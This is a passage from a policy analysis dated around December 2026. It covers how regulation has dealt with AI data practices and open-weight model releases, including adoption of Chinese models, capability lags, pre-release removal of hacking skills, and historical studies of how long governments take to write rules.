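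This account fits the American cases fairly well. Litigants have had to use copyright law for disputes that are partly about privacy and competition. No federal law dealt with face scans, so the nationwide plaintiffs suing Clearview had to rely on unjust enrichment, a general claim that the appeals court called speculative. Illinois already had a biometric privacy law, and its residents got the best settlement terms.

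The argument fits Europe poorly. The EU had a strong privacy law before ChatGPT, but companies still trained on chats by default there, and Clearview kept its photographs. A good law does not help much when it can't be enforced against a company. Ramzanali and Lenhart also don't offer a way to measure regulatory debt, so a forecaster can use the idea to explain why an American rule may be weak but not to calculate how weak.

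Developers can also redesign their systems to avoid rules that rely on old definitions. Yew and Judge describe three techniques that companies present as protecting privacy but can also use to place data outside existing law. Some forms of encryption allow training on data that the developer never sees in readable form. Federated learning trains on each user's device and sends back only changes to the model. Synthetic data is computer-generated text or images, which may let a developer avoid asking the original authors for consent. Google told EU officials that giving priority to such techniques would make it hard to show compliance with the AI Act's planned requirements on datasets. Yew and Judge do not deny that the techniques can protect people. But if a rule covers only "personal data" or "copies", a forecaster should expect some developers to use these techniques to benefit from the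 data without the rule applying.

### Verdicts as of December 2026

The three-way test gives different answers for the same practice in different places, so each row below names its jurisdiction.

| Practice | Where | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping pirated book collections | US | Removed at Anthropic; gap open for other developers |
| Training on scraped pages | US and Britain | Gap open |
| Training on scraped pages | EU | Continued under real conditions, with relief for older models |
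| Training on chats by default | US | Gap open |
| Training on chats by default | EU and Britain | Continued under real conditions |
| Scraping faces for a search database | EU | Continued unchanged: locked in |
| Scraping faces for a search database | Britain | Undecided until the courts finish |
| Scraping faces for a search database | US | Continued under real conditions, in states with biometric laws |

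The EU verdict on scraped pages depends on developers mostly honouring machine-readable refusals. If regular audits showed that they do not, the verdict would change to lock-in. The verdict on chats is even weaker. A right to refuse counts as a real condition because the company must leave out the people who use it, but it would mean almost nothing if only 2 or 3 percent of users did. Regulators could find out by making developers publish the share of users who refuse.

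The verdict on Clearview in the EU concerns the company's collection and storage of data rather than police use, which regulators largely prevented. Clearview sells nothing in the EU, but regulators also ordered it to stop collecting data and delete what it held. By April 2025, when Solomon published its investigation, there was no sign that it had done either.

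## Open-weight releases

European regulators know who holds Clearview's photographs but still have not managed to get them deleted. They would not know whom to order to delete an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, without telling the developer.

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost at once because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved copies, and some put them back online.

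Nobody can undo a release, but developers can stop releasing. A new model's weights normally become public only if the company that paid for the training publishes them, and it could decide otherwise next time. Hosting a model and building products on it also take continuing work by identifiable firms. A forecaster who asks whether open-weight AI will be locked in is therefore asking about four layers at once:

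- copies, the files that people have already downloaded;
- derivatives, the models that others have made by retraining or compressing a released one;
- commercial dependence, the reliance of firms' products on these models;
- the norm of release, developers' habit of publishing the weights of new models.

### Copies and derivatives

Regulators can restrict copies of a released model at the places where people get them. Most developers download models from Hugging Face, an American company that a court could order to remove a file. Cloud companies that run models for paying customers are just as easy to find. Private copies are much harder to find, though a government can still make it a crime to possess one. In February 2025 the British government announced an offence of possessing AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police would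 mostly find such tools while investigating something else.

Copies of open-weight models lose commercial value quickly because a better free model usually appears within months. Hardly anyone would build a product on the 2023 LLaMA now. But an old model becomes less dangerous only if the world's defences improve. Developers can patch software, so an old copy matters less for cyberattacks than it might for helping someone make a biological weapon.

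Derivatives make open-weight models harder to trace. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. Many are probably trivial, such as copies of a model stored at lower numerical precision, so the number is better evidence of how easily people modify models than of how many modified models they use.

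*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to imitate particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and making one took as few as 20 photographs. In May 2025 Civitai, the site that hosted most of them, banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. This rule on derivatives made the variants harder to find, but it did not remove the files people had already downloaded or the base models from which anyone can make more.

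### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Download counts overstate the number of users, since servers often fetch the same file again when they restart, but they are a fair guide to which models are gaining popularity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. By 2026 Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

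Memorandum also reports that Chinese open models went from almost no queries in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to more than 400 models. These developers shop around on price, so the share among all businesses is surely lower.

Companies choose open-weight models mostly because of cost. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters now reviews documents with a model adapted from Qwen instead of Anthropic's Claude, and that the legal technology firm Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

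### Would removal take years?

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The foreword compares these models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that if Chinese models become established in the same way, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

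Evidence that the companies gave the committees suggests a shorter time. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), it estimated that replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". A carrier had to send crews up its towers to remove a radio, whereas a company that has kept its own training data can use it to adapt another model.

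DoorDash's estimate deserves some skepticism. Producers facing a ban tend to exaggerate its cost, as the makers of CFCs did, but a company under investigation for depending on China has reason to play the cost down. DoorDash also has engineers who know which models it runs, and many companies don't. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an independent developer identified it. A firm using Cursor could have been relying on a Chinese model without knowing it.

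IANS reports that Airbnb uses Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures would not have revealed this use. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would make any later ban much easier to carry out. This recommendation is the one most worth a forecaster's attention, because a ban could not be enforced if nobody knew which products contained the banned models.

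The cost of switching also depends on the available alternatives. The chairmen complain that no American model matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together. Amazon released a partial substitute, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. If it or a successor becomes good enough, the chairmen's estimate that switching would take years will look far too high.

A firm's dependence on an open-weight model can also become expensive without any government acting. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. On the day its weights were due, he found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot. Firms can keep using the version they have, but they may have to pay for the next one.

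### Three months behind, or six

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. This lag gives governments some time to see what a new capability does before it appears in a model that anyone can download and keep.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay with an index of general ability. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had scored higher by 3 December, so open models were then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

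The 93-day figure grows by one each day until a better open model comes out, and then drops. The delay at release is a better basis for forecasting how soon a capability will spread. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Ergo. These delays show no steady trend, and a forecaster could reasonably use two to six months. Raschka points out that developers may have had private models that reached each score earlier, so the delay behind the best existing models may be longer.

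The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. The best open model in that field in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap has averaged four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the cyber gap was probably narrowing.

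Few governments can write a rule in that time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote one within five weeks of the flash crash, but the rule was narrow and the agency already had the legal power to make it. New Zealand's rule on petrol took 22 years. If a government starts to legislate only after a closed model shows a dangerous skill, open models will almost certainly have the skill before the law passes. A rule might work if it is already in place and requires every new model to pass a test.

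### What governments have decided

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and chose to wait. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reported in July that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to permanently rule them out. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this choice an "evidence dilemma", which is similar to Collingridge's dilemma.

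An American restriction on open-weight models would have less effect now than when the NTIA reported. At that time, Meta had just released the strongest open model, and a federal rule could have stopped its next one. Two years later the strongest open model came from Moonshot in Beijing, over which American regulators have no authority. The NTIA's decision to wait was not necessarily wrong, since an early restriction might have given Chinese developers the lead sooner. But a forecaster who tracked only American dependence on open models would have missed the larger change, that the leading developers were now outside American jurisdiction.

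In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted every model whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved nothing, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight development.

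The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating open-weight models. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from its technical documentation requirements, but not from its duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

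Most people who adapt a released model don't have these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat them as developers only if adapting the model takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and few adaptations come close.

Yew and Judge list open-source release among the techniques companies use to seek regulatory exemptions, and add that companies exploit vague definitions of "open". Moonshot doesn't call Kimi K3 open source, and the commercial terms of the model's licence would probably disqualify it from Europe's open-source exemption anyway.

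American policy in 2026 has mostly concerned where a model comes from. Some government departments have banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek, but private companies may use them, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may sell to it but does not stop them from downloading its models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these measures would restrict publishing weights as such, and several of the proposals would increase it.

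### Removing a skill before release

Developers have to remove anything they don't want in a published model before they release the weights. Safety training on a finished model is a weak barrier because anyone with the weights can train it away. The House Homeland Security Committee foreword puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability at an earlier stage. This ability had risen steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything. In the test, each model received the source code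 of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left it far more capable than K3, which had come out three months earlier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran the test itself. The cuts would probably matter even less to an attacker with time for more than three attempts. The comparison of the model with and without the cuts is still valuable, since hardly any developer publishes one. It suggests that much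 of the hacking skill comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product.

The method may work better for knowledge that has little to do with a model's ordinary uses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models lost little general ability and resisted long attempts to train the knowledge back in. They could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

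Moonshot also said that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is voluntary, and it permits stronger open models whenever closed developers release stronger ones.

Governments could use the interval between a model's launch and the publication of its weights to test the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined its hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3.1 Pro's interval was about as long. A law could require such testing and let the testers delay publication. This would cost the developer little, because it is already selling access to the model. However, eleven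 days is short for a thorough test, and only the Chinese government could impose a longer wait on Moonshot.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models are the main competition for a handful of American companies. Any host can run a published model, so no single firm sets its price. The House chairmen accept this, writing in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

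Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital, bank or foreign government that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone, and the developer cannot switch the model off, raise the price or change its behaviour. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their alternative to open weights is to depend on American or Chinese firms for a service their offices may soon be unable to do without.

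Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model directly. Cooper and colleagues needed Llama's weights to measure what it had memorised, and the researchers who tested unlearning needed the same access. Such work on closed models mostly requires the developer's permission. Without this research, regulators would be less informed when writing rules on copyright or safety.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning what a criminal can do with an open model beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. They found that most studies of misuse at the time had not done so. This is a good point that much of the alarm about open models still ignores.

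### When misuse cannot be undone

Evidence of marginal risk has since grown, mainly in hacking. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. The House chairmen also cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

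Attackers misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the targets. A developer can do none of this when the attacker runs the model on their own computer. Open weights help attackers more by removing this oversight than through any difference in the models' skill.

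Open-weight releases also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open access helps people check old software that nobody else would pay to review, and a maintainer with no budget can use a free model for this. After a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures that October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. He had previously been less worried about the risk, and he meant the question in his title seriously.

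Being unable to recall released weights matters less when people can repair the damage. If an attacker uses an open model to find a flaw in a browser, the browser's makers can fix it, and the attacker's copy of the model becomes less useful. There is no similar update for human immunity. The argument for restricting publication is therefore strongest for models that would help someone make a pathogen, and it would hold even if open weights did more good than harm in software. A government that accepts this argument, and also thinks open weights do more good than harm in software, would leave most releases alone and require a test for a few specific dangers before publication.

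### Verdicts on the four layers

The verdicts below are for December 2026.

| Layer | What a rule could still reach | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Hosting sites, cloud services, firms' servers | Gap open | Gap open |
| Derivatives | Hosting sites, and products whose makers disclose the base model | Gap open | Exempt, apart from a few costly ones |
| Commercial dependence | Public contracts, cloud services, firms' own products | Gap open for companies; removed where departments ban Chinese models and staff comply | Gap open |
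| Norm of release | Each developer, before it publishes | Gap open | Partly exempt for smaller models; continued under real conditions for the largest |

The European exemption for smaller open models is a doubtful case of lock-in, because legislators defended it mainly as help for research and small firms and might have granted it even if few such models had existed. The treatment of derivatives fits the definition better, because a regulator could not have supervised everyone who already adapts models. The verdict on the largest models assumes that developers outside Europe will comply. Moonshot and Alibaba want European customers, so they have more to lose than Clearview did, but the Commission has only been able to fine them since August 2026.

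If Congress banned Chinese models from American business in 2027, people would keep using their private copies as before. Large firms would probably replace the models they knew about within a year, but some derivatives would remain unnoticed in other companies' products. The ban would barely affect the norm of releasing open weights, because Moonshot would keep publishing them for everyone else.

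China's government is best placed to end the norm of open-weight releases. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and Chinese developers publish most of the leading open models. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to the House chairmen. If it did, within months the only new weights near the frontier would be those that Amazon and a few other companies chose to publish. American firms would keep the Chinese models they already had, but those would soon fall behind.

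## What studies of policy lag have measured

Open-weight models tend to match closed ones within two to six months, so a forecaster needs to know how quickly governments can write a rule. Published estimates range from about five weeks to a century. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure the time between different events.

Policy lag is the time from a defined starting event to a binding rule. It consists of recognition lag, from the starting event to official acknowledgement, and response lag, from acknowledgement to the rule. Its length depends heavily on which events are chosen. For CFCs, the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning, a little over two years after the report of the ozone hole, and about sixty years after the invention of the gas. The American ban on most CFC aerosols came only four years after the first warning. A lag figure is therefore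 of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which two events it spans.

### From scientific warning to global action

The longest commonly cited lags come from environmental policy. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviews 101 publications on the subject, more than 40 percent of them about climate change. It cites figures that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compiled for a 2015 report on the time between the first scientific publication on a problem and global action. The lag was 13 years for ozone, 55 to 58 years for mercury, the pesticide DDT and PCBs (oily chemicals once common in electrical equipment), and up to a century for climate change. UNEP attributes the ozone lag partly to industry resistance and partly to the slow flow of information at the time.

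Policy lag measured to the date of global action can be much longer than the lag in a single country. The United States cancelled most farm uses of DDT in 1972, according to Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, but governments did not adopt a worldwide treaty covering it until 2001. If the UN measured the DDT lag up to that treaty, American farmers faced a binding rule in roughly half the published time. The longer figure would badly mislead someone forecasting a rule in one country.

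The UN report split its lags into two phases, one from scientists' early warning to their confidence about the cause, and the other from effective action in one country to global action. It omits the period in between, when scientists are confident but no country has acted, which is the part a forecaster most needs.

Individual cases give some idea of policy lag. Researchers discovered acid rain in North America in 1963, and Congress passed legislation to address it 27 years later, in 1990. For much of the 1980s, a federal programme studied the problem while the decision was delayed. In Asia, vulture numbers collapsed during the 1990s, and more than 95 percent of the birds had died by early 2002. In 2004 researchers traced the deaths to diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers gave to cattle whose carcasses the vultures ate. India banned its veterinary use in 2006. Nearly all of this delay came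 before anyone knew the cause. The response was then quick, probably because vets could switch to another painkiller that did not harm the birds.

A third case is still open. Coho salmon died in large numbers for decades in streams near Seattle and other cities of the American north-west before chemists identified the cause, a substance that forms when a tyre preservative reacts with ozone. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci report that neither the United States nor the European Union has banned the preservative. Tyres need something to stop them cracking, and replacing the preservative is harder than switching cows to a different painkiller.

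The review by Hocherman and colleagues cites a 60-year lag for PFAS between the manufacturers' first evidence of harm, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and guidelines for drinking water. That figure looks wrong, because 60 years from those dates would end around 2030. In the United States, the first advisory level for PFOA came about 40 years after that evidence, and the first enforceable limits came a little over 50 years after it.

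### Why environmental rules take so long

Hocherman and colleagues group the causes of response lag under five headings, and stress that they reinforce one another.

The first is that pollution usually does its damage long after it starts. A government must therefore impose costs now to prevent harm later, and most people give distant harm little weight. They also find it hard to understand how slow systems behave, so waiting to see looks more sensible than it is.

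A second source of delay is the amount of proof officials demand. In southern Italy, where criminals dumped toxic waste, officials responded to early findings of illness by commissioning more studies, and a decade passed before the evidence persuaded them. American chemicals law long let companies sell a substance without testing it and let regulators act only on evidence of risk, which gave manufacturers a reason not to look for any.

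Industry opposition is the third and most familiar cause. It can delay part of a rule even when the rule as a whole succeeds. American strawberry growers, for example, won an exemption from the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide.

Economic models are a less obvious cause of policy lag. Analysts who compare a rule's costs and benefits reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly discount rate. Preventing $100 million of damage in 50 years is worth about $37 million today at a rate of 2 percent and under $9 million at 5 percent. A rule costing $20 million would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent and fail at 5 percent, even though the hazard is the same.

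The last category is political lock-in, where the arrangement of parties, ministries and levels of government keeps a subject off the agenda. Turkey took 12 years to ratify the UN climate convention because its government saw the treaty as a threat to growth. Italy lagged 10 to 15 years behind other industrial countries in adding environmental aims to its other policies, until a coalition with a green agenda took office.

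In most of these environmental problems, the damage becomes visible long after the cause, which makes the cause easy to dispute. AI practices vary widely in this respect. A fake video or a chatbot's dangerous advice can do harm within a day, and the victim can often name the product. If people gradually lost the ability to check an AI's work, nobody could say on which day the harm began. The environmental record is a fair guide to how long rules on gradual harms will take, but forecasts based on it would probably overestimate the delay for rules on immediate harms.

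For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked specialists to date the first warnings about 14 well-known hazards and describe how governments responded. The earliest warning, about injuries from radiation, dates from 1896. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain introduced dust controls for asbestos factories in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, so its lag was 33 years or 101, depending on which rule counts. If the count starts in 1955, when researchers identified asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, the lag to the ban was 44 years.

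The agency's editors blamed a lack of political will more than a lack of information. They also treated the standard of proof as a political choice, ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt". A government that acts on weaker evidence will have a shorter measured lag for the same hazard, even if it works no faster.

The European Environment Agency's second volume, from 2013, added two causes of delay that apply directly to AI. By the time researchers have confirmed a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume that the new version is safe. AI developers replace their models within about a year, so a careful study of harm will nearly always describe a withdrawn product. The agency also observed that owners of technologies that need a huge initial investment tend to earn the money back before anyone seriously reduces the risk,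 which applies more to data centres than to scraping.

Neither volume can supply a typical lag, since the editors chose famous failures.

### From official listing to phase-out

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, offers a cleaner measurement because the same agency records both dates for every substance. Officials first place a hazardous substance on a list of "very high concern". They may later move it to a second list with a "sunset date", after which companies may not use it without special permission. Bourguignon, Parent and colleagues (2018), in *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children*, measured the time between listing and sunset date for 52 substances. It averaged about seven years, and rose from 6.5 years for substances listed in 2008–2010 to 7.7 for those listed in 2011–2013.

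The true average is almost certainly longer, because the calculation left out 42 other substances that officials had listed between December 2013 and July 2017 but had not yet decided to phase out. These cases are right-censored, meaning that the awaited event had not happened when observation stopped. Dropping them removes the slowest cases from the sample.

This is a response lag, so it should be short compared with lags that start at the first warning. Somebody had already recognised the hazard, the law existed and the agency had a procedure. The response still took seven years, partly because the sunset date deliberately gives companies time to change.

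The number of substances a procedure handles each year matters as much as the time each one takes. REACH dealt with about ten a year. Bourguignon and colleagues guessed that 1 to 2 percent of the roughly 145,000 chemicals registered in advance with the EU were hazardous, or 1,450 to 2,900 chemicals. At ten a year, dealing with them would take 145 to 290 years. A government that examined AI models one at a time would face a similar queue, and most models would be obsolete by the time it reached them.

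### From invention to regulation

Other figures measure the lag from the date of an invention. People often quote 23 years for aviation, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, and 58 years for the telephone, from Bell's patent in 1876 to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. For nuclear power, the lag was only four years, from the first controlled chain reaction in 1942 to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

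None of the three figures is a good measure of how long a binding rule takes. Britain passed a law in 1911 that let the government forbid flights over particular places, eight years after the first flight anywhere. Congress put interstate telephone companies under an existing commission in 1910, so the American lag for telephones was 34 years if measured to rules, and 58 only if measured to a dedicated agency. The nuclear figure is short because the government built the technology itself, in secret, during a war, so nobody outside government had a practice to regulate. An independent safety regulator did not start work until 1975.

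The measured lag also depends on the starting event. The 1926 law came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flights, but 12 years after the first scheduled passenger airline opened in 1914. American aviation companies wanted the law because they thought the public would not trust aircraft without federal safety standards, so this case is weak evidence about the lag for rules that an industry opposes.

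Some informal notes from 2013 collected further cases to judge how fast Western governments would react to AI. Telephone hackers were making free calls in the mid-1960s with "blue boxes", devices that imitated the phone company's signalling tones. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in 1986, and serious prosecutions began around 1990. Self-driving cars first completed a long desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011, though largely because Google lobbied for it. The law required officials to write rules under which companies could test the cars, but it did not settle who would be liable for a crash.

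The notes concluded that governments take roughly a political cycle to react, so an AI could become dominant over half a decade or more without meaningful political control. They also predicted that high-frequency trading would face no significant rules for years, because New York and London would resist them. This was about right, since the EU's rules came five years later.

The collection's cases were hand-picked and may not be representative, but its estimate of several years to two decades is a reasonable rough guide to how long new American legislation takes for a technology that no agency already oversees.

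### Six AI milestones in four jurisdictions

The most direct attempt to measure the lag for AI is an informal analysis from 2026. It took six milestones between 2017 and 2025, covering language models, self-driving vehicles and the prediction of protein structures. For each one it looked for three dates in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States:

- **T0**, when a developer announced the capability;
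- **T1**, when a government first formally recognised it;
- **T2**, when a binding rule took effect.

Recognition lag is T1 minus T0, and response lag is T2 minus T1. Recognition lag is negative if a government wrote about a capability before anyone demonstrated it. Observation stopped on 31 December 2025, and a milestone with no binding rule by then counted as unfinished.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the EU's recognition lag for ChatGPT was about −19 months. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. Adding the two gives a total lag of about 32 months from ChatGPT's launch.

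| | Median time from announcement to binding rule | Individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months, or 31 by another count | GPT-4: 5.0; ChatGPT: 8.5; self-driving vehicles: 9.5 |
| European Union | Between 32.1 and 62.2 months | ChatGPT: 32.1 |
| United States | None; too many cases unfinished | Self-driving vehicles: 24 |
| United Kingdom | None; too many cases unfinished | |

China was fastest on every milestone for which it had a rule. None of the four had a binding rule aimed at AI that predicts protein structures, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which could be relevant to biological weapons. Governments generally recognised a capability quickly, and most of the delay came between that recognition and a binding law.

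The analysis is useful mainly because it separates these two parts and keeps the unfinished cases visible. Its headline numbers need more care.

One Chinese median implies a rule within a year and the other a wait of about two and a half years, so they cannot both guide a forecast. The 31-month figure comes from a count that merges milestones, presumably so that those covered by the same regulation count once. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are an obvious pair to merge because one Chinese regulation covered both, and merging them removes a short lag and raises the median. With so few cases, a forecaster is better off using the individual lags than either median.

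The European range has the same problem, though it is less visible. Counting back 62.2 months from 2 August 2025 gives the end of May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and counting back 32.1 months gives the launch of ChatGPT. Both ends of the range therefore come from one law taking effect on one day, so the range is a single observation of European speed measured from two starting points.

For the same reason, lags seem shorter for newer models, although there is no evidence that legislators worked faster. GPT-4 came out less than 34 months before observation stopped, so any completed lag for it had to be shorter than that. Slower responses to recent milestones were still unfinished when observation stopped.

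The choice of T2 could also change the results. The European lag for ChatGPT is 44 months if T2 is August 2026, when the European Commission could first impose fines, and 56 months if T2 is August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends. California's law on the most advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026, one day after the observation window closed. Whether the American case for ChatGPT is still unfinished depends on whether a state's rule counts.

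The analysis compared its results with aviation and the telephone and concluded that AI rules were coming unusually fast. But it compared the first binding rule for AI with the creation of a dedicated agency for telephones. It also relied on completed cases, while most cases in the two English-speaking countries were unfinished. China has certainly been fast, but the record so far does not support the claim for the United States.

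The Stanford AI Index found that US federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. The rise is good evidence that officials were paying more attention to AI, but a count of regulations does not show how long any practice had gone without a rule, or whether the new rules changed anything.

### The first reactions to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch is a good natural experiment because every government faced the same product on the same day, 30 November 2022. The dates below can be checked against official records, and one of them corrects the 2026 analysis, which put China's draft rules at about 170 days after the launch. China's internet regulator published them on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the launch.

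| Date | Government action | Days after launch | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Britain publishes a policy paper on AI | 119 | No |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | 120 | Yes |
| 11 April 2023 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 | No |
| 15 August 2023 | China's rules take effect | 258 | Yes |
| 30 October 2023 | US president signs an executive order on AI | 334 | Partly |
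| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | No |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 976 | Yes |

Britain and Italy reacted within a day of each other, but only Italy's action was legally binding. Italy's data protection authority did not need a new law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already let it restrict unlawful use of personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

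Italy's 120-day lag was short partly because the EU data protection law it used was already in force. That law took 76 months to go from the Commission's proposal in January 2012 to application in May 2018. Chinese officials had also written rules before ChatGPT's launch, on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", China's term for machine-generated media. The deep synthesis rules covered software that generates text and answers questions, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. On a strict reading, China had a binding rule on chatbots 41 days after ChatGPT appeared.

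The American order worked in a similar way, using a 1950 law on defence production to make developers of the largest models report to the government. It also shows that a quick rule may have little lasting effect, since a new president revoked it in January 2025, after less than 15 months in force.

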